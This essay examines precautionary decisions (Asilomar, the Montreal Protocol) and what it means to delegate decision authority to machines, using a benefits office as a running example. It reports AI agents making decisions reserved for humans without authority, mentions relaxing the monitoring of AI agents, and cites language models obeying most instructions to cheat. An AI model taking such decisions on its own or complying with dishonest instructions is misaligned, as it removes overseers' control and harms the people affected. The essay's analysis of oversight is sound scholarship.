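In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter calling for a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that harmful bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 a larger group met at Asilomar in California and recommended temporarily extending the halt and matching the safety precautions for each type of experiment to its risks.

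Given what biologists knew, the pause was a good bet. It would delay some useful research, but an escaped pathogen might be impossible to contain. The pause was also temporary, so it would have been easy to correct. However, it was no more enforceable than Szilard's. The precautions lasted because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted guidelines based on them in 1976.

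Asilomar did worst at giving the people affected a fair say. As Aidinoff and Kaiser note, almost everyone there was a life scientist, though people living near the laboratories would share the risk. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, got a hearing only because their mayor called one in June 1976, on the evening the federal guidelines came out. A citizens' board then met in public twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. Researchers explained their plans to non-specialists, and outsiders debated competing safety measures. In February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal ones, including regular inspections.

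Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser partly credit the hearings, which they say created clear rules and public trust. That is plausible, but Cambridge also had the advantage of Harvard and MIT. It is safer to conclude that two years of argument did not drive the research away. The whole process from 1974 to 1977 comes much closer to passing the test than the meeting alone, which fails it.

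### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest of the four cases. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. At the time of the agreement, CFCs were the probable but unconfirmed cause of the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so if the countries had waited and CFCs had proved to be the cause, they could not have undone the damage quickly, whereas they could easily have lifted an unnecessary limit.

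The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, which made joining more attractive as membership grew. Companies that had developed substitutes also gained from the limits. Members had to review the limits at least every four years, and a large majority could tighten them without negotiating a new treaty, which they did repeatedly. In 2016 they also agreed to cut back hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but strongly warm the climate. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

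Poorer countries had less influence over the Montreal Protocol at the start. Only 24 countries signed it in 1987, and China and India stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990 to help pay for the switch away from CFCs. They got a better deal by staying out, which suggests that the power to refuse can matter more than taking part in the negotiations. A small country that used few CFCs would have had much less bargaining power.

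### Is virtue visible only in hindsight?

The Montreal Protocol is easy to call virtuous now that the ozone layer is recovering. A sceptic could object that the test only identifies choices as virtuous after they have succeeded, so nobody facing a real choice could use it.

But a good bet is different from a good result. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) discusses whether to define disasters ex post, by what actually happens, or ex ante, by the prospects beforehand. The first condition of the test is ex ante in this sense. Asilomar would still have been a reasonable precaution if all the experiments had proved harmless.

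This raises the question of which probabilities to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, but nobody in 1975 could determine the objective chance of a laboratory epidemic. Greaves tentatively favours evidential probabilities, which are those that a person's evidence supports. These suit a practical test better, although two careful people may still interpret the same evidence differently.

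Some of the other conditions are easier to check at the time. Anyone could have read the review clause in the Montreal Protocol in 1987, or counted the non-scientists at Asilomar. It is harder to tell whether a course will sustain itself, as Wallach's confidence about preparedness shows. Lenton and colleagues describe one possible sign, which is that a system near a tipping point tends to recover more slowly from small shocks. Researchers have detected this in climate and ecological records. The evidence from societies is much thinner, and a slow recovery would show only that a change was near, not that it would be good, so the sceptic is partly right about this condition.

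### Who decides what counts as better?

The more difficult objection is that "better" has no neutral meaning. A patent holder and a patient can agree on every fact about BRCA testing and still disagree about whether the ruling improved matters. Calculating expected value doesn't settle the disagreement, because someone has to choose the values. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk research, argues that the popular definitions based on expected value remain very similar to older ones built on a techno-utopian vision of the future. If so, a formula that appears to leave the choice of values open may still reflect its authors' hopes.

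In 2015, an audience member raised a version of this problem with Wallach, asking who should choose the arbiters of morality. He replied that he wouldn't mind if the people in the room did, and that society should look for "good-faith brokers" with little to gain for themselves. Disinterested advisers are useful, but the people at a breakfast meeting of a foreign-affairs institute in New York are a narrow group to choose them for everyone. Good faith isn't enough to solve the problem either, since the people at Asilomar also acted in good faith.

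The condition of a fair say is a better answer, though an incomplete one. It prevents one group from quietly using its own values, but it doesn't reveal which values are right. The Cambridge board could agree on inspections without a shared theory of the good. If some people think a fair process has produced the wrong result, correctability gives them a reason to accept it for now, since they can reopen the question later.

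Neither condition fully protects people who cannot take part. Most of those who will benefit from the ozone layer's recovery were not alive in 1987, so no hearing could have included them, and others had to guess what they would want. Those others could fairly safely assume that future people would not want more skin cancer, but few choices about technology are that easy to make on other people's behalf.

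## What it means to delegate decision authority to a machine

People who object to a decision need to find whoever can change it, and this is harder when a machine takes part in the decision. The head of the benefits office is legally the decision-maker, but an officer's name is on the file and the software supplied the answer. Which of the three decided the claim depends on what "deciding" means.

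### Authority and its lookalikes

Decision authority is the recognised right to settle a question so that others act on the answer. When an officer grants a claim, the cashier pays it without reassessing it. The economist Herbert Simon defined authority from the perspective of the person who obeys. In a passage quoted in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), a worker accepts a boss's authority by letting the boss choose what the worker does, within limits Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance". For example, the cashier will pay £412 on an officer's word, but not £4 million. A machine has authority in the same sense if people or other machines act on its output without reopening the question.

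Decision authority is different from capability. A program on a researcher's laptop might calculate housing benefit more accurately than any officer and still have no authority, while an incompetent officer's refusals are binding until somebody overturns them.

Technical access does not give an AI agent authority. An agent with the password to the payments account can send money whether or not anyone has given it the right to. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes access from authority. It calls for AI companies to disclose which resources their agents can use without approval, which decisions only people may authorise, and every case in which an agent made one of those decisions anyway. Such a decision may take effect even though the agent had no authority to make it, just as a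 forged cheque sometimes clears.

Influence changes what a person decides, but that person still makes the decision. Finding a claim in the fraud pile may sway an officer, but she still has authority over the claim as long as she can grant it without breaking a rule or asking permission.

Authority matters most in cases that no rule covers. Economists call the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open "residual control". In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI will tend to move this right from local managers to headquarters. Managers have held it partly because they knew things they could not easily write down or pass on. As AI turns more of that knowledge into data, headquarters has less reason to leave decisions to them.

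Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write about authority moving from some people to others, but something similar can happen when a machine takes over a decision. The ten benefits officers each had a slightly different idea of what made a claim suspicious. If the software sends every claim with a fraud score above 5% to an investigator, the judgment of whoever chose that threshold replaces all of theirs. So some of the authority that appears to have passed to the machine has really passed to the head of the office or the software supplier.

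### Automation, delegation and abdication

Automation, in the narrow sense, means that a machine carries out a judgement a person has already made. A machine that applies a fixed rule, such as the £2,000 income limit, only carries out the decision of the rule's author. Someone who delegates leaves some of the judgement to the machine but keeps the right to take it back, whereas someone who abdicates hands over the judgement and gives up that right.

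In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw the lower boundary differently, normally reserving "delegation" for tasks more complex than a simple subroutine would handle. Complexity is a useful sign, but it can mislead. A tax formula can run to hundreds of lines and require no judgement, whereas answering the short question "do these two people share a household?" is almost all judgement. Fraud scoring counts as delegation because no person picked the weights. An office that acts on the score has delegated the decision about who looks suspicious, but not the decision about who gets paid.

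The boundary between delegating authority and abdicating it depends on what the right to take authority back includes. That right could cover overturning the machine's decisions, stopping it from making more, or both. Tomašev and colleagues rate tasks by how far their effects can be undone, so drafting an email ranks as more reversible than sending one. A benefits office may be unable to recover money its software has already sent, but it has not abdicated its authority if it can still switch the software off.

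In economics, Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" more narrowly than usual, for an arrangement in which the boss cannot overrule the subordinate at all. They call something closer to the ordinary meaning "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without asking first and the boss can step in later, but only with difficulty. Their example is a president whose powers a legislature can take away only through impeachment.

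The cost of reversing a decision can make the right to intervene worthless. Suppose reversing one of the software's decisions costs the office £200 in staff time, and each mistake costs it either £50 or £1,000. If the office weighs only its own money, it will reverse the £1,000 mistakes and knowingly let the £50 ones stand. If the cost of reversing a decision rises to £1,500, perhaps because the trained officers have left, the office will let both stand, even though it still has the right to reverse them.

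### Scales of automation

Engineers have long preferred to treat delegation as a matter of degree. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, proposed ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 and applies it to the benefits office.

| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
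|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | An officer works out the claim alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every possible award |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the three likeliest awards |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The file reads "grant, £412 a month" |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if a person approves | An officer clicks "yes" and the money goes out |
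| 6 | Acts unless a person objects within a limited time | The money goes out at five o'clock unless an officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | Officers get a daily list of payments |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | Officers can look up a payment |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if it decides to | Officers hear about the payments that the software selects |
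| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, ignoring people | Nobody in the office has any part in it |

The step from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of doing nothing. An officer who falls behind at level 5 holds up payments, so claimants complain and the head of the office learns of the problem. At level 6, payments go out on time however far behind she is.

A system's place on the ten-level scale is a poor guide to whether anyone could take the authority back. One office might be able to shut down a level 8 system in the middle of a workday and carry on by hand, while another depends completely on a level 4 system because none of its staff can work out a claim without the system's suggestion.

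Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also objected to rating a whole system with a single number. They divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and a designer can automate each of these four functions to a different level. The sorting software automates much of the analysis but selects no awards. A standing order that pays a claimant every month fully automates the action and leaves nothing to decide. Authority over a claim lies mainly in selecting the decision, although whoever controls the analysis can strongly influence that decision.

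AI research now has a scale of its own, which Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed for rating more than sixty research tasks:

- At 0, AI adds nothing.
- At 1, it is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up.
- At 2, it assists with parts of the task, and a person reviews everything.
- At 3, it collaborates, doing large chunks of the work under close direction while a person makes the decisions.
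- At 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.
- At 5, it works from beginning to end with little or no human involvement.

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic has adopted the scale under the labels AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic placed 26% of its own AI research at AL4 in August 2026.

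This scale measures how much of the work AI does, which is only loosely related to which decisions AI is allowed to make. At AL4, a person approves the result, but they might spend a day checking it first or approve it in two seconds. Pistillo and colleagues therefore track separately how far companies have delegated the work, its review, and the decisions about it. They also point out that Epoch AI's list includes choosing the next experiment but omits safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. A company could average high on the scale while reserving all such safety decisions for people, or average lower while having delegated some of them to AI.

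### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what gets decided. Their model explains how a person can keep formal authority while losing real authority.

In the model, a principal and an agent choose among at least three projects that look identical at first. Both make some effort to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and whoever fails learns nothing. At least one project is so bad that an uninformed party would rather do nothing than choose at random.

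The principal has formal authority, so if she is informed, she picks her own favourite project. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

An officer and a piece of claims software fit this description fairly well. Suppose that the software knows the right answer with probability 0.9, and that the officer's chance of working it out falls from 0.6, when she has plenty of time, to 0.05, when she can only glance at the file:

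| | *E* = 0.6 | *E* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The officer knows, and decides | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Only the software knows, and the officer approves | 0.36 | 0.855 |
| Neither knows | 0.04 | 0.095 |

The software now has real authority over more than 85% of claims, up from 36%, although the software has not improved and nobody has changed the rules about who decides.

The officer can have good reason to approve a proposal she hasn't checked, because a proposal from an informed agent has some value to her as long as their aims overlap. Aghion and Tirole measure the overlap with a number α between 0 and 1. If her favourite project is worth 1 to her, the agent's favourite is worth α to her on average. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect a payoff of *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α. When α is 1, the fall in *E* from 0.6 to 0.05 reduces this only from 0.96 to about 0.91. When α is 0.2, it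 drops from 0.67 to 0.22. Losing real authority to a machine therefore reduces her expected payoff only slightly if its recommendations serve the office's purposes, but greatly if they don't. An officer who has stopped checking will find it hard to tell whether they do.

A better machine also gives her less reason to check. In the model, the principal's benefit from a little more effort is proportional to 1 − α*e*. If α is 0.8 and the software's chance of being right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that benefit falls from 0.6 to 0.28. She will sensibly check less, and more real authority will move to the software without anyone deciding that it should. Overload and urgency have the same effect. Aghion and Tirole show that when a project will soon be out of date, the principal does best to investigate only briefly or not at all.

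The effort needed to become informed varies with the task. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs, which a computer can verify, with open-ended research, which takes expensive human labour to assess. Within a single benefits claim, an officer can check a sum in seconds, but the household question might take her an afternoon.

An uninformed principal still has some power if she can demand evidence. Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" if the other party can verify it instantly and without effort, and "soft" if it is only a suggestion. In one version of their model, an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent shows her hard information ruling out the projects that would harm her. Similarly, an officer with no time to work out a claim could insist that the software show her the lease and the payslips. A fraud score of 7% doesn't help her in the same way, because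 she can't verify it from anything on the screen.

The model fits machines less well, partly because an uninformed agent in it admits his ignorance, since a blind guess could hurt him too. Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. If the software always produces an answer, then at *E* = 0.05 the officer approves a guess that looks like any other recommendation in 9.5% of claims.

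The other difference is in what the principal gains by delegating. Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving up authority is that people try harder when they don't expect their boss to overrule them. They even conclude that the best-run organisation always keeps its managers somewhat overloaded, because a busy boss can be relied on not to interfere. Claims software works the same whether or not an officer overrules it. Its supplier might put less effort into improving a product that customers ignore, but this effect is much weaker. An office that overloads its officers therefore gives up control to the software, as it would to human subordinates, but gains little extra initiative.

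### An adviser whom everyone follows

Suppose the officers have followed the software's recommendation on each of the last 10,000 claims. The office has not given the software formal authority over these decisions, because any officer could have ignored a recommendation without breaking a rule. Who has real authority depends on why the officers agreed, which the record of agreement doesn't show. The officers have it if they worked out each claim themselves and came to the same answer, but the software has it if they can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

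Aghion and Tirole warn against measuring real authority simply by how often a boss overrules subordinates. Subordinates don't bother to propose what they know the boss will reject, so a very powerful boss may rarely need to overrule anyone. Similarly, the officers could end up rarely overruling software fitted to their own past decisions, since it would tend to recommend what they would have done anyway.

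The officers' responses to the software's mistakes are more informative. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberately flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the human approvers override. If the office planted 40 wrong recommendations in a month, officers who overrode 36 would clearly still have a good deal of real authority, while officers who overrode two would have very little. As Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, the result will probably overstate the officers' authority because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

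### A machine that nobody overrides

Suppose an office's software pays claims on its own. Any officer can stop a payment, but none has done so in two years. The office has delegated authority and may also have abdicated it.

The officers might be watching closely and choosing not to interfere. Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who builds a reputation for overruling people only in important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because the boss knows what she is letting through. An officer might likewise notice a £3 error and decide it isn't worth her time. She would still have real authority, because she would step in if the error were £300.

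The officers may also have stopped checking the payments. The office would then have lost real authority, but it could recover it by telling them to start checking again. The worst possibility is that nobody left in the office can work out the correct amount, so stopping a payment no longer achieves anything. The office would then have abdicated its authority, even if the officers could still stop payments on the screen. The office could find out which situation it is in by having the officers process a whole day's claims themselves every few months and seeing whether they can finish.

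This case shows a weakness in defining delegation by the right to withdraw it, because a right that exists only on paper would satisfy the definition. The definition works better with Sienicki and Sienicki's condition that decision rights be effective, so that an arrangement counts as delegation only while somebody could actually take the authority back. An office can then move gradually from delegation to abdication without signing anything.

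### Who answers for the result

When the head of an office lets an officer decide claims, the officer takes on responsibility along with the authority. If she accepts bribes, the head can dismiss her and a court can punish her. Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as including the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, and they intend their framework for both human and AI delegates. A machine can certainly receive authority, since an office can pay claims based on its decisions. It is much harder to see how claims software could receive responsibility or accountability, because neither dismissal nor a fine would punish it. If the office tries to pass responsibility to the software, that responsibility will fall to some other person or organisation, or to nobody.

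Long chains of delegation make it easier for nobody to end up responsible. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically. If one AI agent passes a task to a second, which passes part of it to a third, every instruction may look acceptable while a small misunderstanding at the start grows into a serious mistake. Tomašev and colleagues propose building agents that recognise ambiguous requests and either question them or ask a person to confirm them. That should prevent some mistakes, but somebody still has to be responsible for the rest.

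Wallach's principle of responsibility is that a person or corporation must always answer for what a machine does, and it is one of his main grounds for opposing weapons that choose their own targets. The principle rules out blaming the software, but it leaves open which of the people involved should answer, and organisations may choose badly.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because of a control-room light that showed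 only that the system had sent the signal to close. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

This happens partly because the person with formal authority is easy to identify, whereas finding out who had real authority takes an investigation. Aghion and Tirole describe the traditional legal view that a principal with the power to intervene should share liability when the agent can't pay for the damage. Software can't pay for anything, so on this view the benefits office would be liable for the software's mistakes. Aghion and Tirole also report growing support among legal specialists for taking real control into account. A parent company with two subsidiaries would then be more liable for what they do than one with fifty, because it can watch each one more closely.

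Making liability follow real control would be fairer to the officers, but it could also reward inattention. The head of the benefits office chose not to replace six officers, which sharply reduced the chance that anyone would know the right answer to a claim. She shouldn't be able to plead that she was too stretched to have real control. It would be better to hold people responsible for the conditions they created as well as the decisions they made. If a family were wrongly refused housing benefit, responsibility would then fall first on the head of the office or whoever cut her budget, and on the supplier if it knew about the fault. The officer who approved the refusal is the easiest to blame because her name is on the file, but she had no say in how long she got to read it.

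## The case for letting machines decide

So far the benefits office has mostly been a warning about what an organisation can lose by delegating. But its ten officers made mistakes too, and the case for letting machines decide starts with the people those mistakes hurt. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- Machines can decide some questions more accurately, more consistently or faster than the people who decide them now.
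- Worse decisions harm people.
- Delegating these questions costs nothing that outweighs this harm.
- Organisations should therefore delegate them, and those that refuse are harming people whom a machine would have treated correctly.

Hardly anyone disputes that worse decisions do harm. Whether machines make better decisions than people is a factual question, and the answer depends on the kind of decision. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the downsides of delegating decisions to machines.

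People harmed by a refusal to delegate are easy to overlook. When software wrongly denies a family a payment, the family can blame the software, but when a tired officer wrongly denies a payment that software would have approved, nobody finds out that delegating the decision would have prevented the mistake.

### Human judgement against formulas

Psychologists have compared human judgement with formulas since the American psychologist Paul Meehl took up the question in 1954. In a typical comparison, a clinician and a formula use the same facts about a patient, such as test scores and life history, to predict an outcome that researchers can check later, such as a relapse. The clinician thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues, while the formula gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the results.

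Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 such studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the formula almost always did at least as well as the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a later meta-analysis of studies on health and behaviour by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, but the formula is still the better choice if it costs less and is faster.

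People seem to be good at gathering information and worse at combining it. An officer who has just read three fraudulent claims may judge the fourth more harshly, whereas a formula gives the same facts the same weight every time. Using a formula at all seems to have mattered more than which type was used.

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A man goes to the cinema every week, so a formula predicts that he will go tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Officers learn similar facts, such as that a fire destroyed a claimant's papers. But people who look for exceptions tend to find too many. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when the information included an interview.

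This is strong evidence about predictions that someone can later check, but much weaker evidence about a language model deciding whether two people share a household.

An older argument for leaving decisions with people is that only they have the necessary knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never collect everything that people know about their own time and place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig formalise his argument with the example of a café chain. If only the local manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes, the chain does better when she owns the ovens, because she then has more reason to learn those tastes. If AI can turn what she knows into data, central ownership may be better. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the value of her effort, and α the share of that effort's value she could realise alone. Central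 ownership is certain to be more efficient whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α. For example, if α is 0.2, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when headquarters raises the value of her effort by more than 60%, and it may be more efficient with a smaller rise.

This is a theory about incentives, and it doesn't show that headquarters would decide any particular case better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralisation may weaken people's reasons to invest in their own skills. In the benefits office, that could mean nobody learns how to judge a claim.

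### The bail study

Judges in the United States often have to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on records from New York City to make this prediction. In their simulation, releasing defendants according to the algorithm's ranking could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. If the second figure is right, up to about 42 of every 100 people jailed were held needlessly because the decision was left to judges.

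Comparing the algorithm with judges is difficult because researchers can only see what released defendants did. Suppose a judge jails a man who was drunk and threatening in court, but his file doesn't mention this. The algorithm may rate him as safe because men with similar files behaved well after release, but judges may have released those men because they were calm in court.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by comparing judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Imagine that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and let the algorithm choose ten more to jail. Because the lenient judge released the remaining 80, the researchers know how they behaved and can compare them with the strict judge's 80. If the algorithm's 80 committed fewer crimes, jailing the ten it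 chose prevented more crime than the strict judge's extra strictness did. This method can test the algorithm only on defendants whom some judge released.

Another problem is that the algorithm's target may differ from the real goal. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so "crime" in the headline figures means a missed court date. A judge may care more about violence or racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues found that violent crime could also fall, and that the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. These findings address the problem well for goals that appear in the records, but not for goals that don't, such as a judge's wish to release a woman because nobody else can look after her children.

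The benefits office would face both problems. If it trained its software on the officers' past decisions, the software would learn to repeat their mistakes. If it trained the software on grants that later proved fraudulent, the software would learn nothing about people the officers had wrongly refused, because nobody checks whether a refusal was right.

### Does accuracy give a machine authority?

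Someone who is right more often than you doesn't necessarily have legitimate authority over you. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to explain when better judgment does confer authority. Under his "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate if people act more in line with the reasons they already have when they follow its directives than when they decide for themselves.

A benefits officer already has a reason to pay each claimant what the law allows. Suppose she gets 94% of claims right alone and the software gets 96% right. By Raz's thesis, she has a reason to follow the software. She has to follow it even when she disagrees, because if she accepts its answer only when it matches her own, she will still be right 94% of the time. This is why Raz thought that a legitimate directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons rather than count as one more reason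 to weigh.

*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out other conditions that Raz added. One is that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. People might choose better careers by obeying a machine, but choosing a career is partly how they make their lives their own. The officer has a weaker claim to decide for herself, since the decision is about someone else's rent. Some people hold that certain decisions should stay with humans on principle, however accurate the machine is.

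Another condition is that the authority bases its directives on the reasons that apply to its subjects. Claims software could easily fail this. If people from one postcode have often made false claims, a scoring model may count the postcode against everyone who lives there. This might make its predictions more accurate, but living there is not a reason to refuse anyone's claim.

Raz also wrote in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that their subjects must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether they are legitimate. Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work contradict this requirement, and Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises Raz's account because of it. Machines have one advantage here, because an office can test its software on 10,000 old claims with known answers, which would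 take an officer most of a year. But a claimant who has seen only her own refusal can't run this test, so the office would have to publish the results, and she would need some reason to trust them.

*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* objects more broadly that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. An elected council might set housing policy less wisely than a panel of economists and still have the better claim to obedience. Raz's thesis is therefore most convincing for an officer choosing whether to rely on a tool, and much less convincing as a full account of why a claimant should accept the result.

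### Reasons that people can contest

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so shape and limit what people in the system can do. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.

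Danaher illustrates this with Amazon warehouses. An algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side and workers need the algorithm to find anything. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but none of them could keep track of the stock. Danaher fears that public decisions could become just as hard to understand, and he doesn't think telling people roughly what a system is for would be enough. If the state uses force against a suspected tax evader, he argues, that person must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind the suspicion.

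The obvious reply is to build systems that people can understand. Danaher lists several obstacles: companies keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, governments do so to stop people gaming them, machine learning often produces rules that nobody can explain, and new programs run on top of layers of older ones. These obstacles are serious, but the older evidence for formulas should make us less pessimistic. Much of it came from formulas that add up weighted facts and are simple enough to print on the back of a refusal letter. A formula like that is easier to dispute than an officer's impression, though this advantage shrinks as models become more complex.

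Danaher also accepts that resisting algorithms has drawbacks. Understaffed tax offices miss evasion that software could find, and public services lose the money. He discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that privileged people may dislike automation because human officials tend to favour them. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, since programmers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks careful design might reduce them.

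The ability to contest a decision also affects accuracy. A claimant wrongly refused over her income can bring her payslips, but one refused over a fraud score has no specific fact to correct. The office's error rate may then look lower than it is, because people who were wrongly refused cannot show the mistake.

### What people ask machines to do

The comparison between officers and software also assumes that people give a machine the same goals they would pursue themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which participants could earn more by lying. They saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on. An honest report earned 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

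The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways:

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

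Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat less when they have to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" can hardly avoid seeing that, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the program to misreport the rolls. In a second study, people were offered one of these three ways to delegate but could report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated, and they were about as dishonest as the people in the first study who had to delegate.

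The dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven settings, "maximize accuracy", counted as honest, so a person one notch away counted as a partial cheat. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, both in this die game and in another game about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, although they lost money by disobeying. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obeyed about 95% of such instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

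Warnings helped, but general reminders about fairness did little for three of the four models in the die game. The most effective method was to add an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of each user's instructions, which only works if someone has foreseen that way of cheating. Newer models have replaced all four, so these compliance rates are a poor guide to how current systems would behave. The dial results should stay relevant longer, because they concern what people ask for and the programs involved were very simple. It is less clear whether they apply to decisions worth more than 60 cents.

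Results from other experiments are more mixed. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people treated a language model about as generously whether another participant had chosen to delegate to it or it had taken over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation encouraged cooperation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Neither result contradicts Köbis and colleagues, since the games did not ask people to choose between honesty and profit, but both count against the idea that delegating to machines generally makes people behave worse.

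The danger for the benefits office is that a manager who would never tell an officer to refuse valid claims might readily set the software to "reduce spending by 5%". Officers ordered to cheat claimants might object or leak the order. An office that replaces them with software may decide claims more accurately but lose this protection. Results from Köbis and colleagues suggest that making managers write explicit rules could reduce the risk, though about a quarter of participants who had to write such rules still cheated.

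### When a rare failure cancels the gain

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and each error costs $500. If a machine reduced the error rate from 6% to 4%, the agency would make 2,000 fewer errors and save $1 million a year.

This assumes that the machine's errors cost no more on average than the officers'. The officers' 6,000 errors cost $3 million, or $500 each. If the machine's 4,000 errors cost $750 each, they also add up to $3 million and the saving disappears. An agency that only counts errors could easily miss this.

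The calculation also leaves out the possibility that everything goes wrong at once. If the officers' mistakes were independent of each other, the yearly total would rarely be more than 150 above or below 6,000. When a single model makes every decision, one faulty update can affect all of them. Suppose such a failure would cost $30 million, which is equivalent to 60,000 ordinary errors. If its yearly chance is *p*, the agency gains on average only if

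$1 million > *p* × $30 million,

which means that *p* must be below about 3.3%, or one failure every thirty years. Strictly, *p* is the additional chance of a failure, because officers can all make the same mistake too, for example when headquarters sends them a wrong instruction.

The agency can estimate the ordinary error rate in a few weeks by checking a random sample of decisions, but it has no comparable way to measure *p*. Even if the yearly chance of failure were exactly 3.3%, the machine would have a 71% chance of running for ten years without one. The agency would need almost ninety years without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance was lower. A good record therefore helps the agency estimate the $1 million saving but provides very little information about the $30 million risk.

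The agency can't measure the risk well, so it makes sense to keep trained staff, as the benefits office could, to limit the damage from a failure. If the staff cost $200,000 a year and would halve the cost of a failure to $15 million, the agency comes out ahead by delegating if the yearly chance of failure is below 5.3%. The staff are worth their cost if that chance is above about 1.3%.

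## Decisions that some hold should never be delegated

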